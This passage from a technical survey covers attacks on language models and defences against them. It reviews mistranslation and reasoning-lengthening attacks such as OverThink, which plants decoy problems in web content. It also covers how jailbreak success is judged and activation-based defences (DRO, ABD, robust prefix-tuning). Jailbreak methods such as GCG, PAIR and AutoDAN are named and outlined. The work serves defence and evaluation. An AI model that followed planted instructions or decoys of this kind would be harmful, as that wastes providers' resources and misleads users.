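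Refusing is a poor response to this attack, because the user has done nothing wrong by asking for a translation, and a refusal would satisfy an attacker who only wanted the document to stay unread. The defence has to make the model carry out the original task.

A subtler attack changes a few words of the source text to make the translation fluent but wrong. A summary can fail in the same way, for example by dropping a "not". Even unintended errors can do serious harm, and Wallace and colleagues cite a Facebook translation error that led to a man's arrest. The person who needs a translation usually cannot check it. The defence must restore the right meaning, much as robust prefix-tuning tries to restore the right label.

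The evidence on deliberate mistranslation is less firm than the evidence on jailbreaks. *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* (2024) identifies a flaw in earlier test settings that could make their reported attack results unreliable, and proposes a new setting. A general difficulty is that altering a sentence can alter its correct translation. Yang and Liu's slide with "hardly filler" had the same problem, and free text has no short list of labels to check against.

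### Needlessly long answers

An attacker can also make the model write more without changing the content of its answer. *Chatter Attack* (2026) names malicious users and business competitors as likely attackers. The provider pays for the extra computation while other customers wait, as in a denial-of-service attack on a website. If the model controls a robot or a vehicle, the delay may be dangerous. The paper's attack is itself a prefix, chosen to maximise output length.

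Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are especially vulnerable to attacks that lengthen their output because the number of steps varies widely. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports an attack that increased a LLaMA model's average reasoning length on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 574 to 1,914 tokens. The extra reasoning may have improved the answers, but energy use rose from 4,712 to 12,827 joules and response time from 22.2 to 54.9 seconds.

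Some attacks have larger effects. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), an attack called OverThink plants decoy problems in public web content that a reasoning model later reads, and can multiply the model's reasoning tokens by up to 46 while the answer remains correct. *OverThink* (2025), which introduced the attack, adds that unusually long generations delay other queued requests. The survey also describes DrainCode, which makes code-writing models produce 3 to 10 times as much output. The code still passes 95–99% of its tests, and the attack gets past filters that look for suspicious inputs.

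A defence that looks for wrong or harmful answers will miss these attacks, since the answers are neither. Refusing saves the provider money but turns away an innocent user who asked about a poisoned web page. A hard limit on length would cut off legitimate long answers. Ideally, the model would reach the same answer with its usual, shorter reasoning. A defence that tunes a new prefix for each request would also have to use less compute than it saves.

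### Who decides whether an attack worked?

Anyone can count tokens, so the success of a lengthening attack is easy to measure. For most other aims somebody has to read the output. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a widely used test of attacks and defences, define the attack success rate as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y, g, f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i), y\big).$$

Here $g$ is the attack method, $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the inputs it produces, and $f_T(x_i)$ is the first $T$ tokens of the model's answer. The judge $c$ returns 1 if the answer shows the unwanted behaviour $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. For a text classifier, $c$ only has to compare two labels, but for a generator it can be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, another language model with written instructions, or a person.

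Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on *red teaming*, the practice of attacking a system to test it. To measure whether attacks succeeded, 39 papers used trained classifiers, 35 used language-model judges, 14 used refusal-phrase matching and 13 used human annotation, often in combination. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

Phrase matching is the crudest method, because it counts every answer without a listed phrase as a success. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing $T$ alone could shift the result by up to 30%, presumably because a longer answer has more room for one of the phrases. They fixed $T$ at 512 tokens. They also found that many commonly used judges failed on awkward cases, such as an answer that begins with a refusal and then complies, or a random harmless paragraph.

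An answer that contains no refusal may still be useless to the attacker. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a claim that translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, but the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They then hired five people to rate 1,361 answers obtained with 17 jailbreaks, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. They treated the median rating as the truth when evaluating automated judges.

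| Judge | Average bias | Average absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, language model with rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT, trained classifier | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.900 |

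The last column compares each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks with the human ranking, using answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. A negative value means that the judge tended to put the less effective jailbreaks first. Souly and colleagues explain this by showing that jailbreaks damage the model's abilities. On Dolphin, a model without safety training, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals elsewhere tended to produce the poorest answers. Their own judge therefore scores quality as well as willingness:

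$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

They designed both this judge and the human test, which may have favoured it, but HarmBench's classifier did nearly as well.

Wan and colleagues had eight automated judges score the same 1,040 answers, which the two Llama models gave under GCG. The judges reported success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, and their agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's $\kappa$ (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), ranged from 0.21 to 0.81. The judges were unanimous on 928 answers and split on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 attacks that had succeeded according to the human labels. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. When a language model graded harm from 1 to 5, counting grades of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

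Their human labels came from one person, the paper's first author, so they are a reference point more than a ground truth. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two human annotators agreed with each other on only 76.0% of answers, while GPT-5-mini agreed with them on 82.3% and 81.2%. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports higher agreement, with the classifier Llama Guard 3 matching a human consensus on 94.8% of 97 answers. All five errors overstated the attack's success. But *MultiBreak* (2026), a test of jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, found that Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A judge built on GPT-4.1-mini wrongly flagged fewer answers in that test but agreed less with people. Evidently, a judge validated on one set of attacks needs to be checked again on another.

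The judge's verdict also depends on which version of the request it receives. Xu and colleagues define success by the original harmful request, because the attack may have disguised it beyond recognition (although their formula for the success rate passes the disguised version to the judge). *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), another survey with experiments, found that HarmBench's classifier could judge the same answer differently when given a different description of the behaviour. It also found that some success rates were low because the model could not carry out the disguised request, which is weak evidence of its safety.

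Finally, the request itself may be harmless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined the ten "political" requests in one published test. Answering one of them would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly acceptable. A high success rate on this set is therefore weak evidence of danger.

### Judge errors and low success rates

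Suppose a defended model faces 1,000 attacks and 10 succeed, a true success rate of 1%. If the judge correctly flags all 10 but also flags 3% of the 990 safe answers, or about 30, the measured success rate is about 4%, and three quarters of the flagged answers are false positives.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the general rule. If $\alpha$ is the true rate for single attempts, the expected measurement is

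$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\,\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1 - \alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge detects and FPR is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. In the example, this is $1 \times 0.01 + 0.03 \times 0.99 = 0.0397$. The 3% is realistic. Measured against Wan and colleagues' human labels, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 2.0% of the unsuccessful attacks, phrase matching 2.7% and OpenAI's moderation service 4.5%.

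False alarms keep the measured rate above zero even when no attack succeeds. If a better defence cut the true rate from 1% to 0.1%, the measured rate would fall only from 4.0% to 3.1%. False alarms also make strong defences look weaker than they are. Xu and colleagues rate a defence by the relative reduction in attack success, $(\alpha - \alpha_d)/\alpha$, where $\alpha_d$ is the rate with the defence in place. A defence that reduces the true rate from 20% to 1% scores 95% on the true rates. With the same judge, the measured rates would be 22.4% and 4.0%, which gives a score of 82%.

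Missed successes, by contrast, lower the measured success rate. HarmBench's classifier missed 21 of the 48 successes in Wan and colleagues' labels and raised only six false alarms, so the measured rate was 3.2% rather than the 4.6% based on the labels.

One can solve the equation for the true rate,

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}},$$

but when $\alpha$ is small the answer depends heavily on knowing the false-alarm rate. Suppose a researcher estimates the 3% by checking 300 safe answers by hand. The standard error of that estimate is about one percentage point. With an FPR of 2%, the corrected success rate is 2%. With an FPR of 4%, it falls slightly below zero, which is impossible. The correction cannot tell a defence that fails once in fifty attacks from one that never fails.

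For the same reason, a margin of error that holds for strong attacks can be badly wrong for weak ones. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on long multi-turn jailbreaks, estimates that its judge wrongly flags about 12% of safe answers and misses about 15% of violations, and that this shifts the measured success rate by about 2.5 points. By the formula above, the two kinds of error cancel to within 2.5 points only when the true rate is between roughly 35% and 54%. At a true rate of 1%, the measured rate would be nearly 13%.

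Comparing two systems with the same judge does not remove the problem, since the judge may make different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. Wan and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in practice. Their human labels showed little difference between Llama-2 and Llama-3, but OpenAI's moderation service made Llama-3 look more than twice as vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%). HarmBench's classifier made Llama-2 look more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), though that gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Most of the moderation service's false alarms on Llama-3 were refusals, typically of requests about bombs or other weapons. Such errors can distort the evaluation of any defence that changes how a model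 refuses, because a judge can count a refusal that names the forbidden topic as a failure.

Success also depends on the number of attempts. If a request succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^K$. This is 98% for $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, the number of answers per request in one published attack. The paper on that attack still compared it with GCG, which got only one answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers from Llama 2 to each of 160 unmodified requests, using a very random setting. Even without a jailbreak, at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests.

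Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make errors. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 3% of safe ones. If the errors were independent, 50 attempts per request would produce at least one false alarm for $1 - 0.97^{50}$, or 78%, of requests. Real errors tend to cluster on particular requests, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a safe model could still appear highly vulnerable.

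## What can stand in for the correct label?

A judge can assess an answer once the model has written it, but robust prefix-tuning needs a standard of correctness earlier, because the operator must describe normal activations before any attacked input arrives. Yang and Liu used labelled training data and kept the examples that the model classified correctly. Free text has no such labels, so anyone defending a chat model has to find a substitute.

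### Why free text has no reference set

A request for help with a letter of complaint could have thousands of good answers. If a dataset supplies one of them as a reference, the model's letter may differ from it in almost every word and be just as good, so comparing the two doesn't show which examples the model got right. Quality also comes in degrees. If a letter is polite and well organised but cites the wrong law, the developer has to decide whether it belongs in the reference set. An automated judge could make these decisions, but its errors would then become part of the definition of normal behaviour.

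The activations are also harder to use in a chat reply than in Yang and Liu's classifier, where the output position always holds the same answer marker. Each output position in a chat reply holds the most recent token, and its activation depends on the topic, the style and how far the answer has got, as well as on the answer's quality.

In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) wrote 200 short questions, all beginning "How to", and recorded the top-layer activation at the last input token in eight chat models, with and without safety instructions in front. Although the questions were so similar in form, the first four principal components accounted for only 29% to 67% of the variance, depending on the model. Much of the rest presumably reflects the questions' topics. A manifold for open conversation would need many more directions, and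 each one added to $Q$ makes the distance loss more permissive. But with too few directions, a good answer on an unfamiliar topic would count as abnormal, and the tuning would pull it towards the topics in the reference set.

### Errors inside the subspace

A perfect reference set would not be enough, because the distance loss does not contain the label. The developer uses labels only to select the correctly classified examples. Principal component analysis then pools these examples, and $Q^{(j)}$ does not encode which class each one belonged to.

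That is why, in the earlier example with $Q = \mathrm{diag}(1, 1, 0)$, an attack could flip a label by moving an activation within the plane. A typical positive review at $(2, 0, 0)$ and a typical negative one at $(-2, 0, 0)$ are both at distance zero, as they should be, since both labels are legitimate. Now let the same coordinates describe a chat model, and suppose that a fluent harmful answer produces $(-4, 2, 0)$. Then

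$$(-4, 2, 0)\,(I - Q) = (0, 0, 0),$$

so the loss is zero here too. The method repairs only errors that leave the subspace.

A harmful answer can lie in the subspace spanned by the reference activations without resembling any reference example, because a subspace contains every weighted sum of its points. This is a problem for a chat model, because a harmful answer can combine features that are normal separately. A sensible reference set would include refusals of dangerous requests and detailed, helpful answers to harmless ones. Its activations would vary with how dangerous the topic is and how fully the model answers, so a detailed, helpful answer on a dangerous topic could well lie in the subspace they span.

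The distance loss should detect nonsensical triggers and GCG's optimised strings, which are unlike ordinary text and so should push activations off a manifold fitted to ordinary text. It may miss attacks in fluent language, which need not push activations off the manifold. Examples are a persuasive cover story, an instruction planted in a document, a decoy problem on a web page, and a source sentence edited so that its translation reads well but is wrong. These predictions are inferred from the geometry, and the available measurements support only part of them.

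### Projecting text onto a learned manifold

The clearest measurements come from classifiers. Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, tested whether attacked texts leave the region that natural texts occupy. Their defence replaces the vector that a language model computes for a whole text with the nearest vector that looks natural, then passes it to a classifier, without adding a prefix to the input.

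The reference data are the unaltered texts of the dataset, and fitting the manifold requires no labels. Nguyen and Luu train a generator $G(z, c)$ to imitate the vectors of natural texts, using a type of network called InfoGAN. The variable $z$ is continuous, while $c$ is a discrete code that selects one of several separate pieces of the manifold. Given a new text with vector $t$, a second network chooses the piece $c_t$. The program then draws $k$ random values of $z$ and keeps the one whose output is closest to $t$:

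$$\hat t = G(z^*, c_t), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{z} \|G(z, c_t) - t\|_2 .$$

The classifier receives $\hat t$ in place of $t$. Unlike Yang and Liu's flat subspace, this manifold can curve and can have gaps.

To test whether attacks move text off the manifold, they measured $\|t - \hat t\|_2$ for three versions of each film review in the IMDB dataset: the original, one altered by BERT-Attack, which swaps words for others that fit the context, and one with the same share of words replaced by random synonyms. The distances for the BERT-Attack versions were clearly different from those for the originals, while the distances for the random-synonym versions were almost identical to the originals'. So replacing words does not push a text off the manifold unless the replacements are chosen to fool a model. This counts against the simple view that fluent attacks stay on the manifold.

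Adversarial examples may leave the manifold because attacks on classifiers typically stop as soon as the label flips. If positive and negative reviews form separate clusters, a review whose label has only just flipped will tend to sit in the gap between them. A jailbreak does not have to end up between two clusters, so the result may not carry over to chat models. Nguyen and Luu also cite earlier work showing that some adversarial examples stay on the manifold.

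The projection was an effective but incomplete defence. On AG's News, it raised BERT's accuracy under the PWWS word-substitution attack from 39.2% to 70.0%, while accuracy on unaltered text fell from 94.39% to 94.29%. On IMDB, it raised BERT's accuracy under BERT-Attack from 1.0% to 33.7%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Across three models, three datasets and three attacks, the projection beat every rival defence in 23 of 27 comparisons. One of the four losses was with XLNet on IMDB under PWWS, where it scored 25.3% against 42.9% for an adversarially trained rival.

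The shape of the manifold mattered a great deal. When Nguyen and Luu used a generator that can only produce one connected piece, BERT's accuracy under BERT-Attack on IMDB fell from 33.7% to 4.3%, and RoBERTa's from 51.6% to 2.9%. A dataset with two or four labels plausibly has few clusters, but it is unclear how many pieces a manifold for open conversation would need, or whether it would have clear gaps at all.

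*Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) relies on the same assumption, under which a detector only has to distinguish texts on the manifold of natural text from texts off it. A reference set of natural text would be easy to collect, but this standard is too weak for a text generator because a fluent set of harmful instructions is also natural text.

### Moving requests along a refusal direction

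Zheng and colleagues use a different substitute for the correct label. They ask only whether the model should have refused the request, not whether its answer is correct. A developer can label this in advance for requests that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless.

They began by asking how *safety prompts* work. These are instructions, placed before the user's text, to be helpful but avoid harmful content. Such a prompt might help the model recognise harmful requests, or it might just make refusal more likely. To find out, they had GPT-3.5 write 100 pairs of questions, each with one harmful and one harmless question that share a verb. In one pair, the harmful question is how to dispose of evidence after a crime, and the harmless one is how to dispose of recyclable materials. The harmful and harmless questions had nearly the same average length (14.0 and 13.8 tokens), so that format and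 length could not explain any difference in the model's activations.

In a plot of the activations on the first two principal components, a straight line largely separated harmful from harmless questions, even without a safety prompt. Adding a safety prompt moved both kinds of question in a direction associated with refusal, but did not noticeably widen the separation. The drawback was visible in Llama-2-chat, which refused 4% of the harmless questions at least once in 20 attempts without a safety prompt and 21% with its official one.

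Their method, Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), trains a soft prefix at the input layer to move the two kinds of request in opposite directions. It starts from the embeddings of a written safety prompt and leaves the model frozen. The first step projects the activation $x$ at the last input token onto four principal components,

$$g(x) = V^\top (x - a),$$

where $a$ is the average activation and the columns of $V$ are the four directions. Next, a logistic regression fitted to the observed refusal rates gives a score

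$$f_r(x) = w_r^\top g(x) + b_r,$$

which rises as refusal becomes more likely. The vector $w_r$ is the estimated *refusal direction*.

Let $x_0$ be the activation with the original written prompt, $x_\theta$ the activation with the trained one, and $\Delta = f_r(x_\theta) - f_r(x_0)$ the change in the refusal score. With $l = 1$ for a harmful request and $l = 0$ for a harmless one, the main loss is

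$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\,l \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1 - l) \log\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big), \qquad \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}.$$

If the prefix doesn't change a harmful request's refusal score, the request contributes $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the prefix raises the score by 2, the contribution falls to 0.13, and if it lowers the score by 2, the contribution rises to 2.13. For a harmless request, lowering the score reduces the contribution and raising it increases the contribution.

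A second loss, $\mathcal{L}_h$, has the same form but uses a regression fitted to harmfulness instead of refusal. A third term limits side effects:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_r + \mathcal{L}_h + \beta\, \frac{\|U^\top (x_\theta - x_0)\|^2}{n}, \qquad \beta = 0.001,$$

where $n$ is the length of the activation and the columns of $U$ are all the directions outside the four-dimensional subspace.

The last term resembles Yang and Liu's loss, since $\|U^\top v\| = \|(I - VV^\top)v\|$ for any vector $v$, but DRO's purpose is nearly the opposite. DRO discourages changes outside the subspace and makes its changes inside it, where the distance loss is always zero. In the three-coordinate example, robust prefix-tuning lowers the third coordinate, whereas DRO would move points along the first.

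The label $l$ is available only during training. At inference, the same vectors precede every request, so DRO is a static prefix. It can succeed only if the frozen model already computes some difference between harmful and harmless requests, which the vectors can then use to move the two kinds of request in opposite directions.

The table shows averages over the eight models, each with about 7 billion parameters, with Llama-2's official safety prompt as the starting point. "Ordinary tuning" trains the same number of vectors on example answers. The first three rows give the percentage of harmful requests the models complied with, and the last row gives how often an automated judge preferred their answers to an older OpenAI model's.

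| Test | No safety prompt | Written prompt | Ordinary tuning | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct (harmful questions) | 46.9 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 49.4 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| AdvBench with GCG strings | 54.1 | 13.3 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| AlpacaEval (harmless instructions, win rate) | 65.9 | 62.5 | 56.3 | 63.5 |

With the vectors, the models also refused fewer of the harmless questions not used in training, 2.0% compared with 7.1% with the written prompt. The vectors thus made the models safer and less prone to needless refusal, and training them took only 200 questions and no example answers to imitate.

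The average improvement varied widely between models. On AdvBench, about four fifths of the total improvement over the written prompt came from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, whose compliance fell from 62% to 6%. Five of the other models were already at 3% or below. The starting prompt matters too. With a shortened version of the Llama-2 prompt, DRO cut compliance on AdvBench from 19.1% to 2.5%, but the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 62.6% to 59.6%. With 100 instructions per model, that drop in win rate may be noise.

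The jailbreak row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attack was weak. Zheng and colleagues reused GCG strings that had been optimised against Llama-2-chat and applied them unchanged to all eight models. The strings raised average compliance without a safety prompt only from 49.4% to 54.1%, and Llama-2-chat itself complied with 2% of the attacked requests.

Removing one part of the loss at a time showed what each contributes. Without $\mathcal{L}_r$, compliance on AdvBench returned to 10.0%, about the level of the written prompt. Without the penalty on side effects, compliance was slightly lower than with the full loss (1.0%), but the AlpacaEval win rate dropped to 52.6%. Removing the harmfulness term made little difference with the full safety prompt, but raised compliance from 2.5% to 6.1% with the shortened one.

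DRO is also sensitive to its reference questions. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the harmful questions with AdvBench's instructions, the harmful and harmless questions differed in grammatical form as well as in harmfulness. Compliance on MaliciousInstruct stayed at 1.6%, but the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 63.5% to 59.0%. They suggest that the difference in format made the method focus less on harmfulness. A single estimated direction also may not capture everything that controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), a direction found by gradient-based optimisation induced refusal more effectively than the usual estimate (the difference between average activations) and had fewer side effects. Zheng and colleagues use a different estimate from either of these, and a better one might improve their results.

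The most serious limitation is that somebody must be able to label requests as harmful or harmless. Zheng and colleagues removed ambiguous questions from their data, such as one about smuggling important documents past a security checkpoint, and they acknowledge that real requests are often unclear. Persuasive rewording can make a harmful request look harmless even to a careful reader. Their label also doesn't help with attacks that cause mistranslation or needless length, since the right response to those is not a refusal. Later work uses the same basic substitute. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes DRO as the closest earlier method to its own soft-token version, and it also balances safety on harmful requests against fewer refusals of harmless ones.

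### Keeping activations inside a boundary

A subspace is unbounded, so one remedy is to bound the normal region. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduces a defence of this kind, Activation Boundary Defense (ABD), which edits activations directly at a few layers and uses no prefix.

The "safety boundary" encloses the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses, not those of good answers or safe conversation. The idea is that the model represents requests inside this region as harmful, and that a jailbreak succeeds by moving a request out of it. The defence therefore tries to make a disguised harmful request look harmful to the model again.

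Gao and colleagues based this picture on 32,507 inputs to Vicuna-7B: 20,000 harmless instructions, 8,556 harmful requests and 3,951 jailbreaks from seven attacks. At each layer, they drew a ball around 80% of the harmful requests' activations, and fewer than 40% of the jailbreaks fell inside it. This supports the claim that jailbreaks leave the *harmful* region, but it does not show that they leave the region of ordinary text. In the middle layers, the jailbreaks were closer to harmless requests, though still outside the boundary. A canonical manifold fitted to ordinary requests might therefore accept many of them.

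In another experiment, Gao and colleagues pushed the activations of harmful requests a distance $r$ in a random direction. The model refused over 99% of the requests when $r$ was zero, and at the lowest layer refusals dropped sharply as $r$ went from 10 to 20. They interpreted the drop as marking the edge of the region. But they detected refusals by searching for set phrases, and a large random push can make a model ramble. In one of their examples, the model began a slide presentation after a push of 100. Some of the drop may therefore reflect damage to the model's language rather than a loss of sensitivity to harm.

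The defence squeezes each coordinate $x$ of an activation at layer $l$ towards the layer's average coordinate value $\mu^l$:

$$x' = \alpha^l \tanh\big(\beta^l (x - \mu^l)\big) + \mu^l .$$

The function $\tanh$ is nearly linear around zero and levels off at $-1$ and $1$, so $x'$ stays within $\alpha^l$ of the average. With $\mu = 0$, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1/3$, the harmful answer at $(-4, 2, 0)$ would move to about $(-2.6, 1.7, 0)$, while a normal activation at $(2, 0, 0)$ would move only to $(1.7, 0, 0)$. Unlike the distance loss, this rule can act on a point within the plane if it is unusually far out. Small deviations stay nearly unchanged only when $\alpha\beta = 1$. The search for good settings started from $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, which would roughly halve small deviations.

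The distinction between harmful and harmless comes from the reference data and the search, not from the formula. Gao and colleagues computed the averages from 400 AdvBench requests, attacked the same requests with a GCG string, and searched for the layers and settings that produced the most refusals while altering few layers. For Vicuna-7B, the selected layers included 5 and 12.

After ABD, all the jailbreak activations fell inside the ball, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because squeezing every coordinate towards a common average tends to bring any set of activations closer together. The refusal rates below, which are the percentages of Vicuna-7B's answers on AdvBench that contained a refusal phrase, are more informative.

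| Attack | No defence | ABD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.73 | 99.81 |
| GCG, one string for all requests | 87.50 | 99.68 |
| GCG, a new string for each request | 5.29 | 98.23 |
| AdvPrompter | 82.05 | 97.65 |
| COLD-Suffix | 59.86 | 98.02 |
| PAIR | 28.18 | 91.51 |
| AutoDAN | 2.50 | 20.77 |

Gao and colleagues claim that their defence, ABD, has an average success rate of over 98% against various jailbreaks, but their reported figures average 86.52%, or 84.3% excluding unattacked requests. The claim roughly fits Llama-2, which had much more safety training and already refused 98% of requests under AutoDAN without ABD. In a smaller test of 50 requests, Vicuna-7B with ABD refused 44% under AutoDAN and 58% under DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction. The results for the small model Qwen are uncertain because the main text gives 98.74% under GCG and the appendix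 gives 89.74%.

AutoDAN produces readable prompts and GCG produces strange strings, so the difference in ABD's results against them fits the inference that fluent attacks are harder to correct geometrically. PAIR, in which another language model writes and revises the request, fits less well, because its prompts are also readable and ABD stopped 91.51% of them. Gao and colleagues tuned ABD on GCG, which may partly explain its strength against that attack.

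The side effects appear small. Average answer quality on 1,000 general instructions was 3.33 out of 5 with ABD and 3.28 without, and the time per request barely changed. These instructions cover general abilities, so they are not a demanding test of whether ABD refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Gao and colleagues say that the method depends on the model's existing safety training, because a poorly trained model has no clear boundary for ABD to enforce.

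### Do harmful and harmless requests occupy separate regions?

DRO and ABD both assume that a model's activations reflect harmfulness, but the evidence for this looks contradictory. Zheng and colleagues could separate the harmful from the harmless questions in their matched set of 200 with a line in two dimensions. Gao and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests overlapped in most layers, with no clear linear boundary. When they repeated an earlier analysis that had used 100 examples of each type, a line separated the two types, but it no longer did when they used 5,000 of each.

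The two findings can both be true. Gao and colleagues judged the overlap from plots that compress 4,096 coordinates into two, and points that overlap on such a plot may be far apart in the full space. But separation in the full space can be too easy, because a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions can divide any 4,097 points in general position, whatever their labels. A classifier that separates a few hundred requests therefore shows little until it is tested on new ones.

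*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) ran that test with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to tell malicious from harmless requests using the activation at the last input token. For models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the same datasets but fell sharply on other datasets. Probes trained on a set called ForbiddenQuestions recognised between 0% and 7.5% of HarmBench's malicious requests, and the best result for any probe was 30.5%. One likely cause is that the malicious training examples were questions while the harmless ones were instructions, so the probes learned to treat instructions as harmless.

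Further experiments supported this explanation. A basic classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, with accuracy mostly above 95%. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious requests but keep their structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless requests correctly. After GPT-4o rephrased some of them to remove that structure, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

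Wang and colleagues re-examine the evidence for separability in papers including Zheng and colleagues', but their criticism applies only partly to that paper. Zheng and colleagues matched their questions for form, length and verb, which rules out the crudest shortcuts, and their trained prefix improved refusals on two datasets with different formats. The prefix could still respond to alarming nouns. Their harmless test questions came from the same procedure as the training questions, so the fall in needless refusals may not extend to harmless requests that sound dangerous. The criticism applies more strongly to ABD, because its harmful and harmless examples came from different datasets with no such matching.

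Separability also varies between models. *DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for testing model safety, gave Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct a very low separation score of 1.89 and linked this to the model's poor results on safety tests. It argues that changing the prompt or the detection threshold cannot fix such a model, which needs further training to separate harmful from harmless content. This link is a correlation, and other features of the model could explain the poor results. If the diagnosis is right, no prefix on that frozen model could do what DRO requires, because a static prefix can only use differences that the model already computes.

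Zheng et al., Gao et al. and Wang et al. all took their main activation measurements at the last token of the request, before the model had written anything. A reference set built from these activations can help decide whether to answer, but it contains no examples of normal activations from the middle of an answer.

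## Can a prefix protect every token of a long answer?

Yang and Liu's second prefix corrects a single output position. A 300-token answer has 300 positions, and some of the tokens the model has already written may be wrong or harmful. Yang and Liu did not test their method on such answers, but we can infer a good deal about how it would perform from their timings, the theory of what prefixes can do, and measurements on other defences.

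### Three schedules for the correction

The simplest schedule is to tune the second prefix once, before the model starts answering, and keep it for the whole answer. The operator tunes it using the distance to the canonical manifold at the last input token. The prefix continues to influence later tokens through attention, but the tuning loss covers only the first token of the answer. If a manipulated source text makes a translation drop a "not" at token 180, the loss does not reflect that error.

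The operator could close that gap by measuring the activations at the current output position before each new token and retuning the prefix. This resembles the closed-loop control that Yang and Liu describe, except that output tokens as well as layers would serve as time steps. The control would be incomplete because a new prefix cannot change words the model has already written. If the model has written "Sure, here are the steps", a new prefix can change the activations at those positions, but the words stay in the context and a list of steps is still the most likely continuation. The developer would also need reference activations for every stage of an answer, not just the first token.

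Retuning the prefix at intervals, say before every fiftieth token, is a compromise. The model would write 50 tokens between checks, which is enough for a dangerous instruction. The operator could hold back each block of text until the next check and discard it if the activations look abnormal. This would protect the reader but delay the answer.

### Why a new prefix invalidates stored keys and values

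The key-value cache works because later tokens cannot alter the stored keys and values. A new prefix does alter them, because the prefix is part of the left context $h_{<i}$ in the rule $h_i = \mathrm{LM}_\phi(z_i, h_{<i})$. Changing it therefore changes the activations at every position after it, and with them the keys and values. Only the bottom layer's keys and values for the text stay the same, since the model computes them from the token embeddings before any attention.

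*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves by induction over the layers that the activations at the positions of a learned prompt depend only on that prompt, not on the tokens after it. Prompt positions attend only to prompt positions, so if a layer's inputs there depend only on the prompt, its outputs there do too. An operator can therefore compute the keys and values of a static prefix once and reuse them for every user and every token.

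After a change of prefix in the middle of an answer, the operator can rebuild the store by running the whole text through the model again. For a request of $r$ tokens and an answer of $n$ tokens, rebuilding before every token means processing

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} (r + t) = nr + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

positions. With $r = 100$ and $n = 300$, this comes to 74,850 positions, against about 400 in ordinary generation. Retuning every 50 tokens requires six passes over the text, which together cover 1,350 positions.

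These counts assume one pass per correction. Yang and Liu tuned for five or ten steps, and each step needs its own pass, although the intermediate passes could stop at the third layer because the loss uses only the bottom three layers. But a graphics card can process existing text in parallel, so a rebuild takes less time per position than generating new tokens.

The alternative is to keep the old keys and values. New tokens would then attend to both the new prefix and text still influenced by the old one, a combination that no single prefix could produce. The new prefix would also no longer affect the output position indirectly, through the activations of the text in between. Yang and Liu's experiments don't show how much the correction depends on this indirect effect.

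### Running time

Yang and Liu timed their method on NVIDIA 3090 graphics cards. On SST-2, testing took 0.3 GPU minutes without the second prefix and 1.0 with it. The extra cost per review is

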